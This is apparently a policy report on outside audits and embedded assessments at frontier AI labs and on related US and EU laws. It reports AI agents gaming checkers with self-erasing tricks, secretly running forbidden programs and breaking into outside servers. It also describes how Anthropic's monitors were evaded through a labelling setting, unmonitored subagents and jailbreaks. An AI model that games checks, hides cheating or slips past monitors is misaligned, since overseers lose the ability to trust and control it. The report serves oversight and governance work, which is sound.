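The incident complicates the case for deeper access. To find out the most a model can do, an auditor needs to test it without its safeguards and with realistic tools, which is also when it is most dangerous to people outside the test. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, monitors that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Restricting internet access may make tests somewhat less realistic, but that seems acceptable if it avoids involving people who never agreed to take part. Auditors who ask labs for good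 logging and monitoring also need them for their own tests. AISI has said it intends to have METR review the incident.

### Cost, secrecy and missing standards

Rigorous audits are expensive, and the published estimates may be too low. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of API credits on a single investigation, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost. Brundage and colleagues say that automation and reusable equipment could reduce the price, and that lower-level audits are reasonable where a mistake would do less damage, but they concede that rising stakes may cancel out the savings. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest another way to save money, since auditors can check some claims, such as those about fairness, with many queries and no access to internals.

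Labs also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A lab can build an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the model but not copy it. It can also host auditors in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a lab's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

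These replies are convincing for documents and for work on site, but less so for remote access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some harmless-looking outputs could let someone reconstruct the model, and that designing a secure and flexible interface is an open problem. Brundage and colleagues describe a promising system in which neither the auditor nor the lab has to reveal its secrets to the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried it, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

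Auditors lack common standards, so two of them can use different tools, budgets and definitions of success and both report that a model passed. OpenAI's playbook asks testers to state the exact claim, the system they tested, the budget, the methods they used to get the best performance, and how they checked for cheating and sandbagging. This is good advice, but OpenAI is itself a company that outsiders evaluate, and the playbook also asks testers to include a baseline run with OpenAI's own Codex software. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had. Readers can't judge a clean result without knowing this.

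Brundage and colleagues would go further, with accreditation for auditors and a body that audits them, modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms. They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that if a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal instead of leaving the matter out of the report.

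## How far into the labs have outside assessors been let, and on whose terms?

Outside assessors used to test unreleased models over the internet. By late 2026 a few had also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access to internal data and staff. But the labs still decide whom to invite and most of what assessors may examine, and they can keep much of the evidence out of the published reports.

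### Tests before release

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The 2025 tests of GPT-5 covered areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Assessors can learn a lot about a model from such tests, but little about how the lab uses or supervises it.

METR got somewhat more access with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR had to trust those answers, though a lab risks more by lying in answer to a specific question than by omitting something.

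In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, along with updated answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the work. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't rule out that the communications staff softened something, since part of their job is to protect the company's image.

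### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review an argument rather than test a model. Anthropic's pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", which it defined as the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. It then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. The revisions probably made both documents more accurate, but a reviewer who has helped to improve a report may find it harder to reject.

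In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

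The February report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It found the report's argument weak but didn't review whether the company was right to leave the evidence out, so readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic could have published more.

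### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could already start "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

The four companies answered a detailed questionnaire on their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR also tested some of their most capable internal models and interviewed staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies' answers included information that wasn't in any public document.

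The report's 44 incidents of misbehaving agents include several attempts to hide cheating. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a model at Anthropic that faced a very hard cryptographic puzzle. It decided that a real solution would be too difficult and tried to trick the program that checked its answer. It designed the trick to erase itself. As it ran the cleanup commands, internal features that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation became active. Another model was supposed to write a new program but tried to write one that secretly ran the original in the background.

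These cases are good evidence that models sometimes know they are breaking the rules. The total of 44 is less useful, because it probably depends on what the companies had noticed and were willing to share.

METR also found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power. A rogue agent needs computers to run on, so a company could easily overlook one if it doesn't know who is using its machines.

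The companies had less control over this report than OpenAI had over the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could publish without their approval. But METR left out some supporting context and didn't mark every omission, so readers can't always tell which conclusions rest on evidence they haven't seen.

### What an assessor can find from inside

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a lab for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier lab in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors. METR included the results in the Frontier Risk Report.

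According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting on the computer changed the label, and the agent then went unmonitored. A bug also left subagents, which an agent starts to help with its task, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Simple jailbreaks also reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned the monitors about the attack.

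An outsider with a copy of the monitor could probably have found the jailbreaks remotely. But the labelling flaw was in the system that decided what the monitor read, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote test of the monitor alone could have returned an excellent score and still missed the flaw.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can be safer for the lab, because remote access requires passwords or keys that attackers can steal. Being on site also lets assessors follow up on surprises quickly and spot faults before they cause an incident. If an incident does happen, the contracts are already in place. After the Hugging Face attack, eight days passed between OpenAI's disclosure of its role and its agreement with METR on an investigation.

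One reason for labs to hesitate is that assessors inside the building may overhear trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on certain senior US bank examiners.

The legal risk is harder to deal with. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report about a breach. An assessor's notes on a failed monitor could likewise be used against a lab in a lawsuit. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a lab can avoid creating this evidence by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues admit that the legal risk could discourage labs from taking part. Confidentiality terms could reduce it, but the public would learn less.

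### Seven choices about how to do it

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and make a recommendation on each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
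| How long should they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When should they come? | When the lab chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Constant presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
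| What should they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where should serious concerns go? | No formal route, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The recommendation that assessors stay continuously is based on how quickly labs change their systems. Anthropic could fix the subagent bug in March and introduce a similar one in April, and an assessor who left in between would miss the second. A fixed period is easier to staff, but it encourages assessors to ignore a surprising finding if pursuing it would run past the deadline.

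Other industries already have permanent inspectors. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant. This shows that constant inspection is practical, but these inspectors work for the government and the companies can't remove them, whereas an assessor at an AI lab is there under a contract. Charnock et al. warn that assessors who stay long may grow too close to the lab, and suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically check their findings.

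The recommended scope is also partly untested. METR's pilot covered monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment of security controls. Such an assessment would require a lab to show outsiders how it confines its agents, which is information an attacker would want.

Charnock and colleagues would let labs remove sensitive information before publication, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The lab would publish its own response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, under which a lab could block the findings but would still have to disclose that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but it would also let the lab suppress the results that the public most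 needs. Readers might still draw their own conclusions from the lab's decision to block the findings.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's first deep review

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

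Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before Amodei's pledge to give evaluators ongoing access and is separate from it. The study therefore shows how much Anthropic is willing to reveal, but it doesn't fulfil that pledge.

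The access was still unusually deep. METR saw data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

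The non-public data made some difference to the result. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR got 1.9 times, because it could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models also make it harder to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

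METR could also discount the company's informal evidence. In polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information and did so extensively. METR said the removals included most of the evidence it considered most useful for those conclusions. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

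METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. An outside economist who suspected that a shortage of computing power would soon slow progress couldn't check whether METR had properly considered that.

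McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, making the danger worse. This is a serious argument, because METR was studying the risk that AI progress becomes too fast to control. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with those developers and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

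METR had secured terms in advance that limited the damage from redactions. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed, according to METR's summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell where the gaps are, which isn't always possible with the Frontier Risk Report.

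Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy. METR's criticism in May also looks stronger now, because the report it reviewed had overlooked the kind of partial acceleration that METR later found.

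### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Period | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Four months | Models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
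| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase of planned work | Saved versions of the model, samples of its training and test runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Ongoing collaboration | Models' internal activity |

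METR's task makes sense because a finished model may not show what happened in training. In one example from Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may also show a bad tendency halfway through training and later learn to keep it out of its written reasoning. METR can look for this in saved versions of the model. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors but not yet on its scope.

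Transluce examines the tests instead of the models. Such tests can fail badly. In an experiment at Anthropic, the company's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a significant restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

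Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve safety, but counting it as an outside check on OpenAI would be a mistake.

### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo's assessment is the clearest example of what OpenAI has agreed to. A team of six will work inside the company for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 24 months of work, more than 30 times what METR's single employee put into the Anthropic pilot. The team will assess four claims in two stages:

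- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards it, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo could disprove the third claim with a single transcript but can't fully prove it. The fourth claim is also hard to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra.

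For the first stage, OpenAI provides selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from training, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. The assessment depends heavily on how OpenAI selects this material, as it did with the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has an interest in knowing what outsiders learn about its technology, but an employee who wants to tell Apollo about something managers are hiding would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

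Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo can see the monitoring records and finds a week without flags or scores, it could publish that finding. If it can't see the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

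This rule makes sense because employees can be wrong, and a published rumour could harm the company unfairly. OpenAI also has some incentive to answer, since a refusal would be embarrassing. But readers might still not learn what the refusal was about, because Apollo couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will describe its methods and list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. The redaction terms are close to those Charnock and colleagues recommend, but the assessment lasts four months rather than indefinitely, and the team has much less contact with staff than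 an employee would.

### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function.

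OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

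Both descriptions can be accurate. Saved versions of an unreleased model are among the most valuable things a lab has, and few outsiders have ever been able to examine them. But an employee can ask a colleague a question, or notice a worrying discussion in a channel that nobody thought to mention. Charnock and colleagues would give outside assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, including access to internal communication channels. They accept that these channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business strategy. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to open all of Slack, but it could open the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents.

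The absence of standards is a reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the pilot because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and was acting voluntarily.

### Three dismissed researchers

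Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

The three regard the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. None of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why these negotiations were necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access.

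OpenAI needs rules about what its staff may tell outsiders. Without them it would probably admit no assessors. If the three broke such a rule, the company had a legitimate reason to act. But the case could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was in the right. An engineer on Apollo's approved list who isn't sure whether a detail is confidential now has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the assessors won't know what the engineer left out. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve whistleblowing rights and protect assessors who report concerns through an agreed process. Employees who help assessors need similarly clear protection.

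### Who pays, who asks and who can withhold

Financial ties are the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. METR avoids some of them by taking no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, wants assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties with the labs they assess. It also rules out payments that depend on the result.

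Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But a lab that might make another offer is both a potential owner and the subject of the assessment, so Goodfire should disclose any further talks.

An assessor that takes no money from a lab still depends on the lab to invite it back. METR's record is fairly reassuring, because Anthropic gave it deeper access from August even though METR had published a negative review of Anthropic's risk report in May. One case doesn't show that every lab would react this way, and METR's reputation probably protects it more than a new or little-known assessor's would.

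The choice of questions may affect the result more than payment does. If a lab agrees to an assessment of only one training run, even a fully independent assessor can't report on the others. OpenAI's pilot gives METR freedom within a narrow subject, whereas the Frontier Risk Report asked four companies the same questions, which METR had written. A shared questionnaire can't go as deep, but makes it harder for any one lab to steer the assessor away from its weaknesses.

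The labs' power over publication has not declined steadily as access has grown.

| Work | What the assessors saw | The lab's say over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Questionnaires, internal models, interviews | No approval needed, but some context left out |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its chain of thought, written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
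| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of access to training data, results and staff | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Four months with models, training data and monitors | OpenAI may request redactions, but not of findings for being unfavourable |

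Labs often redact more when they give assessors deeper access, because they have more to protect. If METR had insisted on publishing everything it saw at Anthropic, the company would probably have shown it much less. The public could then have checked the evidence, but METR's conclusion would have been much less informative.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a partial solution to this problem. If a lab fails to resolve a particularly serious issue, the assessor could write a largely unredacted report for a government body. Officials could then examine the evidence without giving competitors information they could use, and they may have the power to demand changes. But labs may be less willing to invite assessors who can report them to the government, and they can refuse this condition while embedded assessments remain voluntary.

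## What do laws and voluntary commitments require?

Embedded assessments are voluntary, and as of December 2026 no American law requires a lab to accept any other outside audit. Laws in force in California and the European Union require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report the worst incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly audit starting in 2028. None of the American state laws requires a lab to log what its agents do.

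### The instruments side by side

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. Its text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse most of SB 53's wording. The table also covers the European rules, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, and the White House Accord, a set of promises that six companies signed in September 2026.

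| Instrument | Binds | From | Logs and monitoring | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Track and document serious incidents | Without undue delay | None, but providers must test | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
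| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | August 2025 | Monitor risks after release, keep incident records 5 years | 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of systems for hiring, credit and similar uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept at least 6 months | Usually within 15 days | For some systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
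| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | January 2026 | Whatever the lab's own framework promises | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | January 2027 | Same | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Framework and audits from January 2028 | Same | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Not yet law | Risk management plans | Yes | Independent verifiers | Not yet law |
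| White House Accord | Six signatories | September 2026 | Internal controls | No legal deadline | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from most of the duties. They must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

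### Why the state laws don't mention logs

Each state law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, how it uses third parties, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight.

Under California's law, each lab decides what to promise in its framework. If a lab promises that a monitor reads every internal agent's transcript, and the monitor reads only half of them, the state's attorney general can sue. If the lab promises only "appropriate monitoring", the same practice may be lawful. The law therefore gives labs some reason to promise less. New York's version is slightly better on this point because it requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while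 California's requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" each one.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Labs may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule applies only to published documents, so it doesn't require labs to keep transcripts.

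A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. In California the lab can set a different reasonable schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois a state agency must agree to the change. These summaries are exempt from public records laws. A lab must publish a report on a model's tests and risks only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only inside the lab doesn't require one.

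### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, secure them against attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights protected by EU law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

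The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. A signatory that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Because there are so few qualified assessors, the second exception could apply often.

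Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. On paper, these powers are stronger than any American state's, because European officials can examine the model instead of the lab's summary.

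The EU AI Act's explicit logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and their providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. The rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A lab's coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it runs on a very capable model.

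### What Illinois will make auditors do

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate had voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to The X Radio, late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and confidential information answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, among others.

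From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have experience with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't tie the payment to the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free API credits like those METR accepted would count.

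The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take away a list of runs will struggle to compare it with billing data.

The auditor's report must state whether the lab has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the lab's internal controls in detail, and list methods and conflicts of interest. The lab has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also receives only a redacted copy, so the state may have to sue to get more evidence than the public has on the passages where the auditor and the lab disagree most.

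The auditor doesn't have to check whether the lab reported every incident it should have, because incident reporting is in a separate section of the Act. An auditor could still examine this indirectly, since the framework must describe how the lab identifies and responds to incidents.

### If an internal agent breaks into another company

Suppose the invoice agent runs on an unreleased model and breaks into a supplier's server while looking for a missing file. It copies customer records and causes $2 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The lab discovers this on 1 December 2026.

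In California, the lab has to report only a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
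- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A $2 million break-in doesn't qualify as any of the first three. It could qualify as the fourth if the agent disguised its traffic to evade the lab's monitor and the lab concluded that this showed a higher catastrophic risk. The lab would then have until 16 December to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

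| Law | Agent didn't deceive the lab | Agent deceived the monitor and showed a higher catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovery |
| EU, model sold in Europe | AI Office, if the harm counts as serious | Same |
| EU, purely internal model | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| New York, from January 2027 | No report | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
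| Illinois, once in force | No report | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours |

The European duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the market. A recital to the AI Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes isn't covered if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The invoice agent would probably fit that description until it copied the customer records, because copying them affects the rights of the people in them. A court would have to decide whether one break-in could bring a whole model under the Act.

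LegiScan's summary gives January 2027 as the Illinois Act's effective date, but The X Radio reported that lawmakers had moved it to 2028. The Act's text sets 2028 dates for the framework and the audits but gives no separate date for incident reports.

None of these incident rules requires the lab to tell the supplier, though a separate contract or data protection law might. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the lab choose an appropriate authority to notify, such as the police.

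The deadlines also don't start until the lab discovers an incident, in California, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred, in New York and Illinois. OpenAI took 54 days to find its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, and those days wouldn't have counted under any of the three laws. If the incident had qualified, the 30 days OpenAI then took to notify the government would have been twice California's limit.

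The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to get around automated checks, which resembles the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, or that the test was designed to elicit hacking. But the test wasn't designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply.

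### Federal bills and promises

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make many more incidents reportable. According to a LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, a model deceiving its developer, and loss of control. The invoice agent's break-in might well qualify as loss of control.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, the government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Competition could make verifiers better, but it could also reward those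 that are easiest on their clients. The bill partly addresses this risk by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the labs.

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, because an incident report helps less if officials can't act on it.

The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require equivalent audits.

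The 2025 versions of two California bills also address auditing. SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The legal defence in SB 813 could attract many labs to certification, but it would also make it harder for victims to win compensation when a body had certified a model carelessly. AB 1405 would complement the Illinois law, which leaves labs to judge whether an auditor is competent.

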